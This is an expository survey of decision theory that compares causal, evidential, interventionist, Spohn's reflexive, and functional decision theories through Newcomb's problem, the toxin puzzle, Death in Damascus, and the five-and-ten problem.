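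Stern rejects this average because there is more than one way to fail to intervene. Suppose Moriah suspects that she plans to colour her skin because of a weird obsession with Halloween. Such an obsession also tends to get children ostracised at school, so her plan may be a bad sign about her social life, but it is not a sign of iron deficiency. The averaging rule would still have her condition on having yellowish skin, so fatigue would again count against the costume.

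He instead has the agent evaluate her *intention*:

U(*x*) = Σ P(K) × V(I = *i*ₓ, K)

Here K ranges over causal hypotheses, each consisting of a causal graph and its associated objective chances, and I = *i*ₓ means that the agent intends to do *x*. In some hypotheses, nothing in the graph causes the intention, so it works as an intervention. In others, something in the graph does cause it, and the agent takes account of what the intention indicates about that cause. Moriah can now worry about an obsession with Halloween without worrying about her iron levels.

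This solves the problem by changing the variable. The agent now compares intentions, which may have causes of their own, instead of acts cut off from their causes. But with this change, the theory no longer gives a verdict that has attracted many people to CDT. The statistician R. A. Fisher once raised the possibility that smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that a genetic trait causes both. Most philosophers, including many evidential decision theorists, think that if this were true, people who enjoy smoking should smoke. On Stern's generalised theory, a smoker who suspects that the gene partly causes her intention has a reason to abstain. Stern accepts this result, on the grounds that if she isn't intervening, her choosing to smoke does raise the probability that she will get cancer.

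### Uncertainty about the chances

Another of Schwarz's objections, which he credits to Stern, applies even when the agent is certain that she is intervening. In Fisher's hypothesis, a gene influences both smoking and cancer. Let I = 1 mean that the agent intervenes not to smoke, and O = 1 that she stays free of cancer. She knows that I and O have no common cause and that neither causes the other. But she doesn't know the chances, and she divides her confidence equally between two hypotheses.

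| | Chance that I = 1 | Chance that O = 1 | Agent's credence in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| H₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Before she acts, her credence that she will stay healthy is the average of the two chances:

P(O = 1) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Her credence that I = 1 is also 0.5, by the same calculation. Now she conditions on I = 1. This was much more likely under H₁, so Bayes' theorem raises her credence in that hypothesis:

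P(H₁ | I = 1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9

Her credence in H₂ falls to 0.1. Each hypothesis treats I and O as independent, so the chance of staying healthy is still 0.9 under H₁ and 0.1 under H₂. Putting these together gives

P(O = 1 | I = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If she had conditioned on intervening to smoke, the answer would have been 0.18. Abstaining looks like excellent protection against cancer, although she is certain it does nothing to prevent the disease.

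The agent has made no mistake in updating her beliefs, as a case from Stern shows. Two meteorologists forecast the weather for the same day, and one of them is right about the chances. The pessimist gives a 0.8 chance of rain in New Orleans and a 0.8 chance of bad air in Shanghai, while the optimist gives 0.4 for each. Someone who trusts them equally starts with a credence of 0.6 in bad air. If she then sees rain in New Orleans, she should trust the pessimist more, so her credence in bad air in Shanghai should rise to about 0.67, even though neither event affects the other.

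The Markov condition limits which objective chances are compatible with a causal graph, but it doesn't directly limit what an agent should believe when she is unsure of the chances. Glymour and Meek's argument needs a limit on those beliefs. Without it, an agent can treat every option as an intervention, use the evidential formula and still act on a correlation unrelated to what she can bring about.

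Stern's first solution was *interventionist decision theory*, which he developed before the generalised version for agents who are unsure whether they intervene. The agent calculates the value of each intervention separately under each causal hypothesis, and then averages the results. Schwarz writes out the formula as

EU(*a*) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(*o* | do(*a*), K) × V(*o*)]

where the inner sum runs over outcomes *o*. The important part is P(K), the agent's credence in each hypothesis *before* she supposes that she has acted. In the smoking example, H₁ and H₂ keep their weights of 0.5 whichever option she considers. Her chance of staying healthy comes out as 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for both options, and she is free to smoke.

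This formula fits the earlier description of an intervention as an operation on a model. An agent couldn't learn that a factor has been deleted from a product, so the deletion provides no evidence about which model is correct. It also doesn't require an actual error term or a twitching muscle. But an agent who reads do(*a*) this way is no longer just conditioning on one of her options, and the two camps no longer share a formula. Stern accordingly denies that P(*y* | do(*x*)) is a true conditional probability. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, maintains that post-intervention probabilities can be considered conditional probabilities of a certain sort. But his result concerns a given causal model, and the problem here is not knowing which model is right.

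Schwarz initially thought that Stern's formula made interventions unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, the agent could treat "box B is full" and "box B is empty" as separate causal hypotheses. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under each, even if she conditions on the ordinary act. This approach is close to the theories of Lewis and Brian Skyrms, which Schwarz prefers.

Schwarz became more doubtful after talking to Stern, as he explains in *IDT again*. If a hypothesis gives probability 1 to box B being full, its contents no longer vary with the prediction. Causal modellers normally require every arrow in a graph to make some difference to the probabilities, so they would have to remove the arrow from the prediction to the box. To keep it, the agent arguably has to treat Newcomb's problem as a single hypothesis, at least if she knows how reliable the predictor is. Stern's formula then has only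 one case to average. The agent will take both boxes only if her decision is independent of the prediction, but she should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever she decides. Schwarz concludes that even Stern's theory seems to recommend acting on a mere correlation in Newcomb's problem.

### Restricting the chances of choices

Stern returned to the problem in *The Chances of Choices* and tried to rescue Glymour and Meek's original formula. In the smoking example, I = 1 favours H₁ because the two hypotheses disagree about how likely the agent is to intervene. If they agreed, her choice would not be evidence for either.

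Stern proves that this holds in general. Suppose that every hypothesis gives a choice X the same chance *c* and treats X as independent of some state Y. If the agent's credence in hypothesis *i* is *w*ᵢ, and Pᵢ(Y) is the chance of Y under that hypothesis, then

P(X | Y) = Σ *w*ᵢ × *c* × Pᵢ(Y) / Σ *w*ᵢ × Pᵢ(Y) = *c*

This is also her credence in X before learning Y, so X and Y are independent in her beliefs as well as under each hypothesis. For instance, if H₁ and H₂ had both given I = 1 a chance of 0.5, her credence that she would stay healthy would have remained at 0.5.

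Stern offers two conditions on genuine choice that could make all the hypotheses agree. Under *chance transparency*, an agent makes a genuine choice only if she is certain of the chance that she will choose each option. Stern connects this with the view, common in the philosophy of action, that we know what we are doing intentionally without having to observe ourselves. Under *chance indifference*, a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance. With two options, each must have a chance of 0.5, because otherwise something other than the agent would be nudging her towards one of them.

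Either condition deals with the smoking example, provided the agent sees her own choice as meeting it. Only chance indifference helps with the birthweight problem. The pregnant woman could be certain of all the chances both before and after she hears from the oracle, so transparency doesn't rule out the correlation between smoking and the baby's genes. But the oracle's news raises the chance that she will smoke above 0.5. If a genuine choice requires equal chances, she no longer has one after hearing the news.

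To restore the choice, Stern has her update on something slightly different from what the oracle told her. She supposes that an outside cause, independent of her smoking and the baby's genes, will make the baby underweight. Her smoking then no longer helps explain the low weight, so it isn't evidence about the baby's genes, and she should abstain.

Chance indifference is a demanding condition because, as Stern acknowledges, people often come to a decision already inclined one way by their upbringing, genes or personality. Newcomb's predictor presumably relies on such inclinations. If an agent's disposition makes her far more likely to take two boxes than one, she fails the condition, and the theory's advice is about a choice she is almost certainly not making. Stern argues only that the condition would make the evidential formula give CDT's recommendations, without insisting that the condition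 is true. He accepts that readers who find it implausible may treat the result as an argument against those recommendations.

### Death in Damascus

Yudkowsky and Soares object to the counterfactuals CDT uses. They say CDT relies on "impossible interventions", in which the agent imagines acting differently while an accurate prediction of the act stays the same. Their main example adapts a story that Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death had planned to find him and does so the next day.

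In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death works from an appointment book that lists where to find each person, based on perfect predictions of human behaviour. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to the agent, and fleeing to Aleppo costs her $1,000.

| | The book lists Damascus | The book lists Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent flees to Aleppo | $1,000,000 | $0 |

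Death's predictions are perfect, so only the outcomes worth $1,000 and $0 occur. An FDT agent recognizes that she will die either way, so she stays and saves her money.

A CDT agent holds the entry in the book fixed while she compares the cities. If *p* is her credence that the book lists Damascus, staying is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *p* and fleeing is worth $1,000,000 × *p*. If she expects to stay, she should also expect the book to list Damascus, which makes fleeing look better, but once she expects to flee, staying looks better. Joyce has proposed that she adjust her beliefs until neither option looks better, which happens when *p* is 0.5005 and each option seems to be worth $500,500. She then picks a city by some method that she can't predict. Death can predict it, so she dies anyway, and about half the time she also wastes $1,000.

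Now someone offers her a truly random coin for $1. Even Death cannot predict how it will land, so if she uses it to choose the city, she has a 50 per cent chance of surviving. By her calculation, tossing the coin is worth $500,500 less the $1 price, and choosing for herself is worth $500,500, so she turns the coin down. Yet she believes that she will certainly die without it, so by her own beliefs she has refused to pay $1 for an even chance of $1,000,000.

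The causal theorist can reply that Death has already written the prediction in the book, and nothing the agent does now will change it. She would live by leaving if the book lists Damascus and by staying if it lists Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper accepted the instability that follows, writing of the doomed man that "Thinking he will do one is reason for doing the other." The same reasoning supports two-boxing, since box B is already either full or empty when the agent chooses.

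Yudkowsky and Soares think this reasoning discards the agent's information that the entry matches her decision. But they concede that FDT's counterfactuals also contain impossibilities, so imagining something impossible can't count against CDT without also counting against FDT. The refused coin is better evidence, because it shows that the agent's valuations diverge from her own beliefs about whether she will live. The causal theorist's reply explains how the agent arrives at those valuations, but it doesn't make the coin any less valuable to her.

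The coin is a problem for the claim that agents should always regard themselves as intervening. By the reasoning in Stern's dissertation, an agent facing a perfect predictor cannot intervene, so she should evaluate her intentions together with what they indicate about the book. She would then stay in Damascus if she had no coin, and would gladly pay a dollar for one. A causal theorist who holds that all genuine choices are interventions can avoid this conclusion by denying that the agent has a genuine choice between the cities, but then could not advise her on which to pick.

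## Intervening on the agent's physical state

In Stern's revised theory, the agent evaluates her intention instead of her act, but she treats the intention partly as evidence about its own causes. An agent could instead set the physical state that produces her act and consider only that state's effects, as Salamon's innards agents do. Every arrow in her model then stands for ordinary physical causation. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem has examined that state, she has a reason to take one box without having to believe that her act changes the past.

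*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) gives the most detailed defence of this view. It argues that causal decision theorists should take one box, although Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976. He had accepted the usual explanation that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, but came to find it self-pitying.

Spohn (2003) explains in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* that a repeated version of the problem had added to his doubts. In this version, the agent faces the boxes once a day for 100 days. A two-boxer will take both boxes on the last day, and a competent predictor will foresee this. She then has nothing to gain by taking only one box on day 99, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day. She ends up with $100,000, while a one-boxer could have had $100 million.

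### The toxin puzzle

Spohn thinks his idea is easier to grasp in a different problem, from Kavka's (1983) *The Toxin Puzzle*. A billionaire offers someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which would be in her account hours before the time to drink it.

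In Kavka's toxin puzzle, an agent is offered money if at midnight she intends to drink a toxin the next day, whether or not she then drinks it. She can't win by planning to form the intention, collect the money and change her mind, because if that is her plan at midnight, she doesn't intend to drink. Hiring someone to kill her if she doesn't drink would give her a reason to do so, but the contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the terms.

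Kavka concludes that we can't adopt an intention just because having it would benefit us. On his account, intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. The million-dollar prize gives the agent a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin, but by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to.

Spohn uses lower stakes, with $10,000 on offer for a few hours of sickness. He thinks a rational agent would decide to drink the toxin, get the money, and then drink the toxin.

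### Adding the decision to the graph

Spohn begins with a *basic decision model*, which contains the agent's acts and *occurrences* such as the prediction or the scanner's reading. It assigns no probabilities to the acts. The agent may expect to do what she intends, but that expectation follows from her intention and doesn't help form it. Without probabilities for an act, the model can't represent how the act depends on its causes, so acts have no parents in the graph. Whatever an act doesn't cause is therefore probabilistically independent of it. The basic model leads to the familiar advice to take both boxes and not drink the toxin.

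But people can think about the causes of their own acts as well as other people's. The *reflexive* model therefore adds a node for the decision. Each value of this node is a whole decision situation, a combination of beliefs and desires that results in an intention. Every act has a decision node as its only parent, but a decision can have effects besides the act. For instance, we often read people's intentions from their faces and gestures. Spohn says that his entire argument depends on the possibility of such additional effects.

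The two reflexive graphs have these arrows:

- Toxin puzzle: decision → drinking → sickness, and decision → scanner's reading → reward
- Newcomb's problem: decision → boxes taken → payoff, and decision → prediction → payoff

Including a decision node in a model is not enough to recommend one-boxing. Ellery Eells, who introduced the reflexive approach in 1982, assumed that an unidentified earlier factor influences both the decision and the prediction. An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about that factor from her act, so she should take both boxes. Spohn instead makes the decision itself the common cause of the act and the prediction.

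Two versions of the smoking example show the difference. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and lung cancer, Spohn says that someone with the desire should smoke, because abstaining won't lower their risk of cancer. But if the desire itself causes cancer, by a route that doesn't involve smoking, a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke. He regards both answers as causal decision theory, since a correlation matters only when the decision produces it.

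### From the reflexive model to a recommendation

The agent knows what decision situation she is in, so that situation has probability 1 in her reflexive model. Spohn compares her options by turning the reflexive model back into a basic one, an operation he calls *truncated reduction*.

Spohn starts by deleting the decision node. The act and the prediction are still correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. Such an arrow would normally run from the earlier event, the prediction, to the later one, the act, but Spohn reverses it. He then cuts all arrows that lead into the act, as a basic model requires. The reversed arrow remains because it leads out of the act. He calls it a "shadow arrow", which reflects a common cause that the graph no longer shows rather than backwards causation.

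The agent now picks the act with the highest expected utility, given the probabilities in this smaller model. In Newcomb's problem, the options have the same values as in the earlier worked example for an agent that sets its physical state, so she takes one box. For the toxin puzzle, suppose that the sickness is as bad as losing $1,000, that the scanner never errs and that the agent carries out her decisions. (The $1,000 is an invented figure.) If *q* is the probability that the scanner has detected the intention, the values are:

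| Variable the agent sets | Drink | Don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| Act | $10,000 × *q* − $1,000 | $10,000 × *q* |
| Decision | $9,000 | $0 |

These recommendations depend on the reversed arrow. If the arrow ran from the prediction to the act, the last step would erase it and the agent would take both boxes. Spohn defends the reversal by noting that some side effects of a decision come later than the act. If the only record of the scan were a report that the machine printed the following evening, the arrow from the act to the report would run forwards in time and survive without adjustment. He argues that when a side effect occurs shouldn't affect the advice, so those that come before the act should be treated the same way.

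He is right that the date shouldn't matter. But one could also treat the two cases alike by cutting the arrow from the decision to the act *before* deleting the decision node. Neither an early nor a late report would then vary with the act, and the agent would not drink the toxin. To prefer his procedure, one must already accept Spohn's claim in the 2003 paper that rationality requires the best decision when the best decision and the best act differ. The reversed arrow represents this claim in the graph but doesn't independently support it.

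Barnett thinks the theory is equivalent to one in which the agent intervenes directly on a node for her policy. He finds that version clearer, because the values of its node are simple instructions such as "take one box", whereas each value of Spohn's node is an entire decision model.

### Why a distant twin makes a difference

As in the earlier worked example, an agent who sets her own physical state defects against a distant twin, because her state doesn't affect the twin's choice, although it does affect the predictor's forecast. The twins may match because they share genes, training or source code, but these influenced each twin separately.

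Spohn agrees that prisoners whose decisions have no link should defect, but in *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) he set out to show how cooperation could be rational in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Spohn and Radzvilas point out in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* that game theorists usually infer from the causal independence of the players' choices that each player should treat the other's choice as unrelated to their own. In a dependency equilibrium, each player instead does what is best given how likely the other's acts are *conditional on their own*. If each expects the other to match them, mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

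To make causal sense of this, Spohn draws a double arrow between the two decisions and treats each as extended over time, so that each can influence the other. This could describe two people negotiating, but distant twins exchange nothing, so in their case the double arrow represents no physical process. Spohn says that even players who cannot communicate should regard their decisions as entangled, because each believes in their common rationality. But that belief connects the conclusions the players reach, and an agent who relies on it is counting more than the physical effects of her own state.

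### A state that existed before deliberation

In the toxin puzzle, the agent hears the offer well before midnight, so she has time to produce the state the scanner will read. In Newcomb's problem, she may not learn about the boxes until after the predictor has examined her state, and it is hard to see how thinking about the boxes now could set a past state.

Spohn replies that the agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and may discover this by deliberating. Most people have never considered whether polar bears live in Africa, but their answer was settled before anyone asked. Likewise, the predictor could have inferred the agent's choice after observing that she was consistently rational, without ever seeing her think about boxes. Spohn admits that it sounds strange to call someone decided on a question she has never thought about, and that this may be the one weak part of his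 account.

The polar bear example shows that a commitment can exist before deliberation, but not that deliberation can create one. An agent already inclined to take both boxes will discover that inclination when she deliberates. If Spohn's argument then persuades her to take one box, her decision comes too late to influence the prediction. The predictor might have foreseen that she would be open to persuasion, but then he was responding to her openness, which she didn't choose by deliberating either. She can still conclude that a one-boxing state would have been better, but two-boxers already accept this. Barnett notes that a CDT agent would bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction if she could.

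In the 2003 paper, Spohn makes the bolder suggestion that the agent should place her decision early *because* doing so gives her a higher expected utility. This is sensible advice about when to make up her mind if she hears the toxin offer at noon. But if she is already standing in front of Newcomb's boxes, placing her decision early is a claim about her own past, and the higher expected utility is no evidence that the claim is true.

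### How far upstream to go

Even if an agent can set some earlier state, it is unclear how early that state should be. Barnett quotes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor may have relied on a gene that determines the choice, or on a detailed study of the agent's childhood. Neither is an effect of her present brain state. If she sets only that state, she holds the prediction fixed and takes both boxes. To get the million, she would have to imagine setting her character, upbringing or genes, depending on what the predictor had looked at.

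Intervening as far back as the genes would reverse some of the advice Spohn wants to keep. A smoker who imagined setting her genes would compare life with the smoking gene to life without it. Since the gene causes both smoking and cancer, she would conclude that she should abstain.

Spohn limits how far back the agent can place her decision. She can place it "as early as the inception of your rationality", but the node must still stand for a decision. Genes and early upbringing may influence the beliefs and desires that lead to an intention, but they are not decisions.

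This makes the advice depend on how the predictor works. Spohn accepts that if the forecast is based on the causes of the agent's rationality, Eells's graph may be correct no matter how early she decided, and she should then take both boxes. He thinks a predictor is much more likely to have observed the effects of her rationality. So the right choice can differ between two predictors with identical records, and the agent usually doesn't know which kind she faces.

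With the usual payoffs and a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, her uncertainty about whether her decision influenced the forecast makes little practical difference. If it did, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing, and if it didn't, $1,000 less. She should therefore take one box as long as she thinks there is more than a 1 in 980 chance that it did. But this calculation helps only if she could decide early enough to influence the forecast, and it assumes that the right variable to intervene on is her decision rather than one of its causes.

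A regress also arises within the theory. If the agent can choose *when* to decide, that choice must come before the decision and needs its own node. Spohn acknowledges that his models don't include this choice, since they take the position of the decision node as given, but he suggests that one could extend them to cover it. Anyone who did so would have to specify when the agent makes the earlier choice, and whether she could have made it at another time too.

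### Carrying out an early decision

Suppose the agent decided in time to drink the toxin and the scanner detected her intention. The next day, the money is already in the bank and she has yet to drink the toxin. Why shouldn't she reconsider whether to drink it?

Spohn answers that being decided includes refusing to reopen the question, so someone who expects to reconsider hasn't yet decided. He grants that people do decide the same question twice. A woman may sincerely intend to marry her fiancé and two weeks later just as sincerely intend not to. But an agent who foresees a second decision about the toxin must regard her first as unreal, and the scanner would not register it as a decision.

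Keeping to a decision takes what Spohn calls commitment power. Newcomb's problem needs very little, because taking one box isn't unpleasant. The toxin puzzle needs more, since the agent has to overcome disgust. Ulysses would have needed a superhuman amount to resist the Sirens, so he was wise to have his crew tie him to the mast.

Spohn's account explains how a rational agent could form the intention and, if her will is strong enough, act on it, but it doesn't show that reconsidering would be a mistake. In an imaginary dialogue with a sceptic, Spohn concedes that someone who decides afresh in front of the glass maximises expected utility by not drinking. He says that he and the sceptic apply the same theory and differ only in how they structure the decision. When the sceptic asks what keeps the agent to her earlier choice, Spohn answers that she is committed by her insight that it is rational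 to be committed.

But the benefit of being committed was the money, which she now has. Her state at noon has no effect on a scan that took place at midnight. If she chooses her state at noon by counting only what it will cause, she will choose one in which she does not drink the toxin.

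## Intervening on the output of an abstract procedure

A calculation has the same answer whoever performs it and whenever they do so, whereas an agent's brain state at noon is distinct from her brain state at midnight and from her twin's. If an agent's choice is the answer to a calculation, she could set that answer in her model and let every system that performs the same calculation change with it. In the earlier worked example, an agent who did this took one box and cooperated with her twin.

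### From timeless decision theory to FDT

Yudkowsky developed this idea as timeless decision theory. His one-sentence version, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, begins, "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". Yudkowsky (2010), *Timeless Decision Theory*, gives the full account. As the reference entry *Timeless decision theory* explains, this account starts from an ordinary causal graph, adds nodes for the results of computations, like the product in Altair's example, and makes the agent's decision one of these nodes. Such a variable is a *logical variable*, because its value is a mathematical fact.

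According to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, the agent conditions on the starting state of its own computation and then infers nothing more from its output about outside influences. A smoker who already knows that she likes smoking therefore doesn't treat her choice as evidence about her genes. But if the agent already knows a consequence of its output, it works out again what that consequence would have been with a different output. Updateful FDT instead holds such observations fixed.

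In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) present FDT as the successor to timeless decision theory and a generalisation of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. Their slogan is "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." They add that FDT still prescribes an act rather than the adoption of a different algorithm.

### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate subjunctive dependence with two calculators, similar to Altair's multiplying machines, that both compute 6288 + 1048. Each display subjunctively depends on the sum, although a cosmic ray might disrupt one of the circuits and make the displays differ. The calculators could even be on opposite sides of the universe, built by species that discovered arithmetic independently.

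"Functional Decision Theory" treats causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends on the display causally, and also subjunctively, since she would have written something different if the display had been different. If the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence, neither color subjunctively depends on the other, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

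A predictor who works from an accurate model of the agent is in the same position as the second calculator. A gene that causes both smoking and cancer is not, because it does not compute the agent's decision. An FDT agent therefore lets the prediction vary with her choice but holds the gene fixed, so she takes one box and smokes. Gibbard and Harper had argued that a rational agent could not consistently do both. Yudkowsky replied that even a CDT agent would treat the two cases differently if she could bind herself in advance. She would commit to one-boxing before the prediction but would see no point in committing to give up smoking.

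### Reading the two formulas

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT as formulas that differ in only a few places. With slightly simplified notation, they are:

CDT(P, G, *x*) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)

FDT(P, G, *x*) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(F(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for her graph and *x* for what she has observed. V is the value of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its probability-weighted average given the conditions after the bar. The instruction argmaxₐ picks the option *a* for which this average is highest. Both theories use all of this, but an FDT agent's graph must include logical connections as well as causal ones.

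The CDT and FDT formulas apply the do operator to different variables. A CDT agent sets ACT, a physical fact about what her body does. An FDT agent sets F(P, G, *x*), a logical variable that stands for the output of the FDT formula when it receives her probabilities, graph and observations. Her model needs only a name for this output, which resolves the apparent circularity of using the formula to find out what it returns. A theorem of Stephen Kleene's also shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

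The other difference is that only the CDT formula contains the term OBS = *x*, which conditions the agent's model on what she has seen. In the FDT formula, *x* appears only in the variable's name, so a new observation changes which variable the agent sets. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent sets F(P, G, full) if she sees that box B is full and F(P, G, empty) if she sees that it is empty.

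Suppose she sees two full boxes and considers taking only box B. With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this output, and she gets the million. With probability 0.01 the predictor makes a mistake and leaves box B empty. Her body would then carry out the output for an *empty* box, which she has not changed. If *q* is the probability that this other output is "take both", the two options are worth:

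One-box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 × *q* = $990,000 + $10 × *q*

Two-box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 × *q* = $10,010 + $990 × *q*

Taking one box is better whatever *q* is. The million is in plain view, yet when she imagines taking both boxes she mostly imagines being shown an empty one. She can do this because she never conditioned on the box being full. (Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent sets her outputs for every possible observation together, which amounts to choosing a policy.)

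### The argument from copies and accurate predictors

The main argument for setting the output is that setting anything else misdescribes the world. Yudkowsky and Soares compare CDT's counterfactuals to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. Similarly, an agent who imagines defecting while her exact twin cooperates knows that one procedure produces both acts, but ignores this when she compares her options.

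Soares and Levinstein use a variant of Death in Damascus to show how much this omission can matter. The agent may now also climb Mount Olympus, which costs $1,001. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods first, which is worth $1,501. As before, Death has already predicted where she will be.

| | Death goes to Aleppo | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Olympus |
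|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Agent climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death goes, climbing pays less than either of the other options, so every standard version of CDT rules it out. But Death is a perfect predictor, so only the outcomes on the diagonal, where Death's prediction matches the agent's choice, ever occur. Among these, climbing yields $500 and the other two options yield $0, so an FDT agent climbs.

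A causal theorist will say that climbing is dominated, meaning that another option would be better for the agent whatever Death has done. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every way of building counterfactuals has its own notion of dominance. If the agent lets Death's location vary with her output, climbing is dominant. Dominance therefore can't decide between the theories, because one has to choose the counterfactuals before applying it.

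CDT's supposition is coherent. A calculator that shows 3159 has malfunctioned, and a malfunction in one machine doesn't spread to another. We can likewise imagine something going wrong in one twin and not in the other. But a deliberating agent is trying to settle how her deliberation should come out, not what would happen if it failed to control her body, and she knows that her twin is carrying out the same deliberation. For exact copies and for predictors who simulate her, setting the output therefore describes what she is settling better than CDT's supposition does.

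### Predictors who compute something else

Many predictors could predict an agent's choice without simulating her. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) imagines one predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Another paints the transparent box the agent's favourite colour, knowing that she will struggle to leave it behind. Neither predictor computes anything like the agent's decision procedure, so on the most natural reading an FDT agent would treat the match between prediction and choice as mere correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory.

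Several people who replied to MacAskill accepted this result for the predictor who looks only at nationality, since an English person can't become Scottish by leaving $1,000 behind. Abram Demski was less sure that the prediction would stay fixed. Perhaps 10 per cent of Scots read a fairy tale as children that inclines them to take two boxes. One of these Scots could suppose that if she took one box, the others would too. The national statistics would then shift a little, though perhaps not enough to change the prediction.

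MacAskill also objects that no sharp line separates a predictor from a mere physical cause. One could start with something like a gene and gradually make it more complicated until it was a full simulation of the agent. At some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one. Two of the replies point out that good advice often switches suddenly. If one hotel's price rises a penny at a time, at some point a traveller should book the other.

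But the two hotels are equally good when the traveller switches. If subjunctive dependence is all or nothing, and the mechanism is right 99 per cent of the time throughout, then the value of one-boxing relative to two-boxing jumps by $980,000 in a single step. An agent who was unsure whether the mechanism computed her function could smooth out the change by weighting the two cases by their probabilities, but this still assumes there is a fact about whether it does. The alternative is to let dependence come in degrees, and Soares and Levinstein concede they have no full theory of when two different algorithms are similar enough to vary together.

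### Supposing a falsehood of mathematics

Even with an exact twin, an agent who intervenes on the procedure's output has to suppose something as impossible as 6288 + 1048 not equalling 7336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a *counterpossible*.

In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a premise known to be false can be used to prove both that the twin would defect and that she would cooperate. MacAskill adds that physics relies on mathematics, so when he tries to imagine the closest world in which a sum has a different answer, he imagines one without atoms or electrons, where nothing is worth choosing.

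Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, before anyone knows whether it is. An FDT agent also only has to answer questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her procedure had a different output, which requires much less than a complete theory of impossible worlds.

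The comparison with mathematicians helps while the agent is deliberating and doesn't yet know what her procedure will return. But a mathematician who assumes a conjecture is false may be hoping to derive a contradiction and then drop the assumption. The FDT agent has to keep her assumption and draw sensible conclusions from it, even if she could prove it false.

Demski replied to MacAskill that CDT would eventually face the same problem as FDT, because physics is itself mathematics. Another commenter answered that one can model a physical system mathematically and still ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed. That question has a definite answer even if the change violates physical law. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. The need to reason from impossible premises is therefore an objection to FDT that has not been shown to apply to CDT.

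### The five and ten problem

The danger of reasoning from a false premise is easiest to see in a choice with no predictor. A program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It has access to its own source code and decides by searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars". When it finds one, it takes the $5 if x is higher and the $10 if y is higher. In the logic it uses, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false.

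Let S be the statement "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0." Suppose that the program will find a proof of S, if one exists, before any proof that favours the $10. Given such a proof, it would take the $5. The first part of S would then be true because the program gets $5, and the second part would be true because the program never takes the $10. A proof of S would therefore guarantee that S is true.

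The program can follow this reasoning about itself. By Löb's theorem, if a system of arithmetic can prove that a statement is true provided that it is provable, then the system can prove the statement. So a proof of S exists, and the program finds it and takes the smaller bill. Every step of its reasoning is valid. Researchers call S a *spurious counterfactual*. Jessica Taylor notes in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* that the agent's certainty about its own act is self-fulfilling.

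Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that avoids this trap by searching through outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it looks for a proof that some option leads there. It takes the first option for which it finds one. A false premise could mislead this program only through a proof that it will not take some option. But the program would then take that option, so the proof's conclusion would be false. As long as arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists.

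The protection covers only the program's evaluation of itself. Soares and Fallenstein also apply the method to advising a second program that always chooses Low, when High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. It is easy to prove that the second program never chooses Medium. Because a false premise implies anything, it is then also provable that if the second program chose Medium it would get 3, and the first program may name Medium as the best option. What follows logically from an output can therefore differ from what would happen if the agent chose it. The method also needs unlimited power to search for proofs, and it breaks down when chance affects the outcome, because there may be no proof of what an option leads to.

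### Why swapping the function does not help

An agent might hope to avoid impossible premises by asking "what if I used a different function?" instead of "what if my decision function had a different output?", since running a different program is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares call this variant FDT′. Its agent imagines using each function on a list, then copies the behaviour of the best one.

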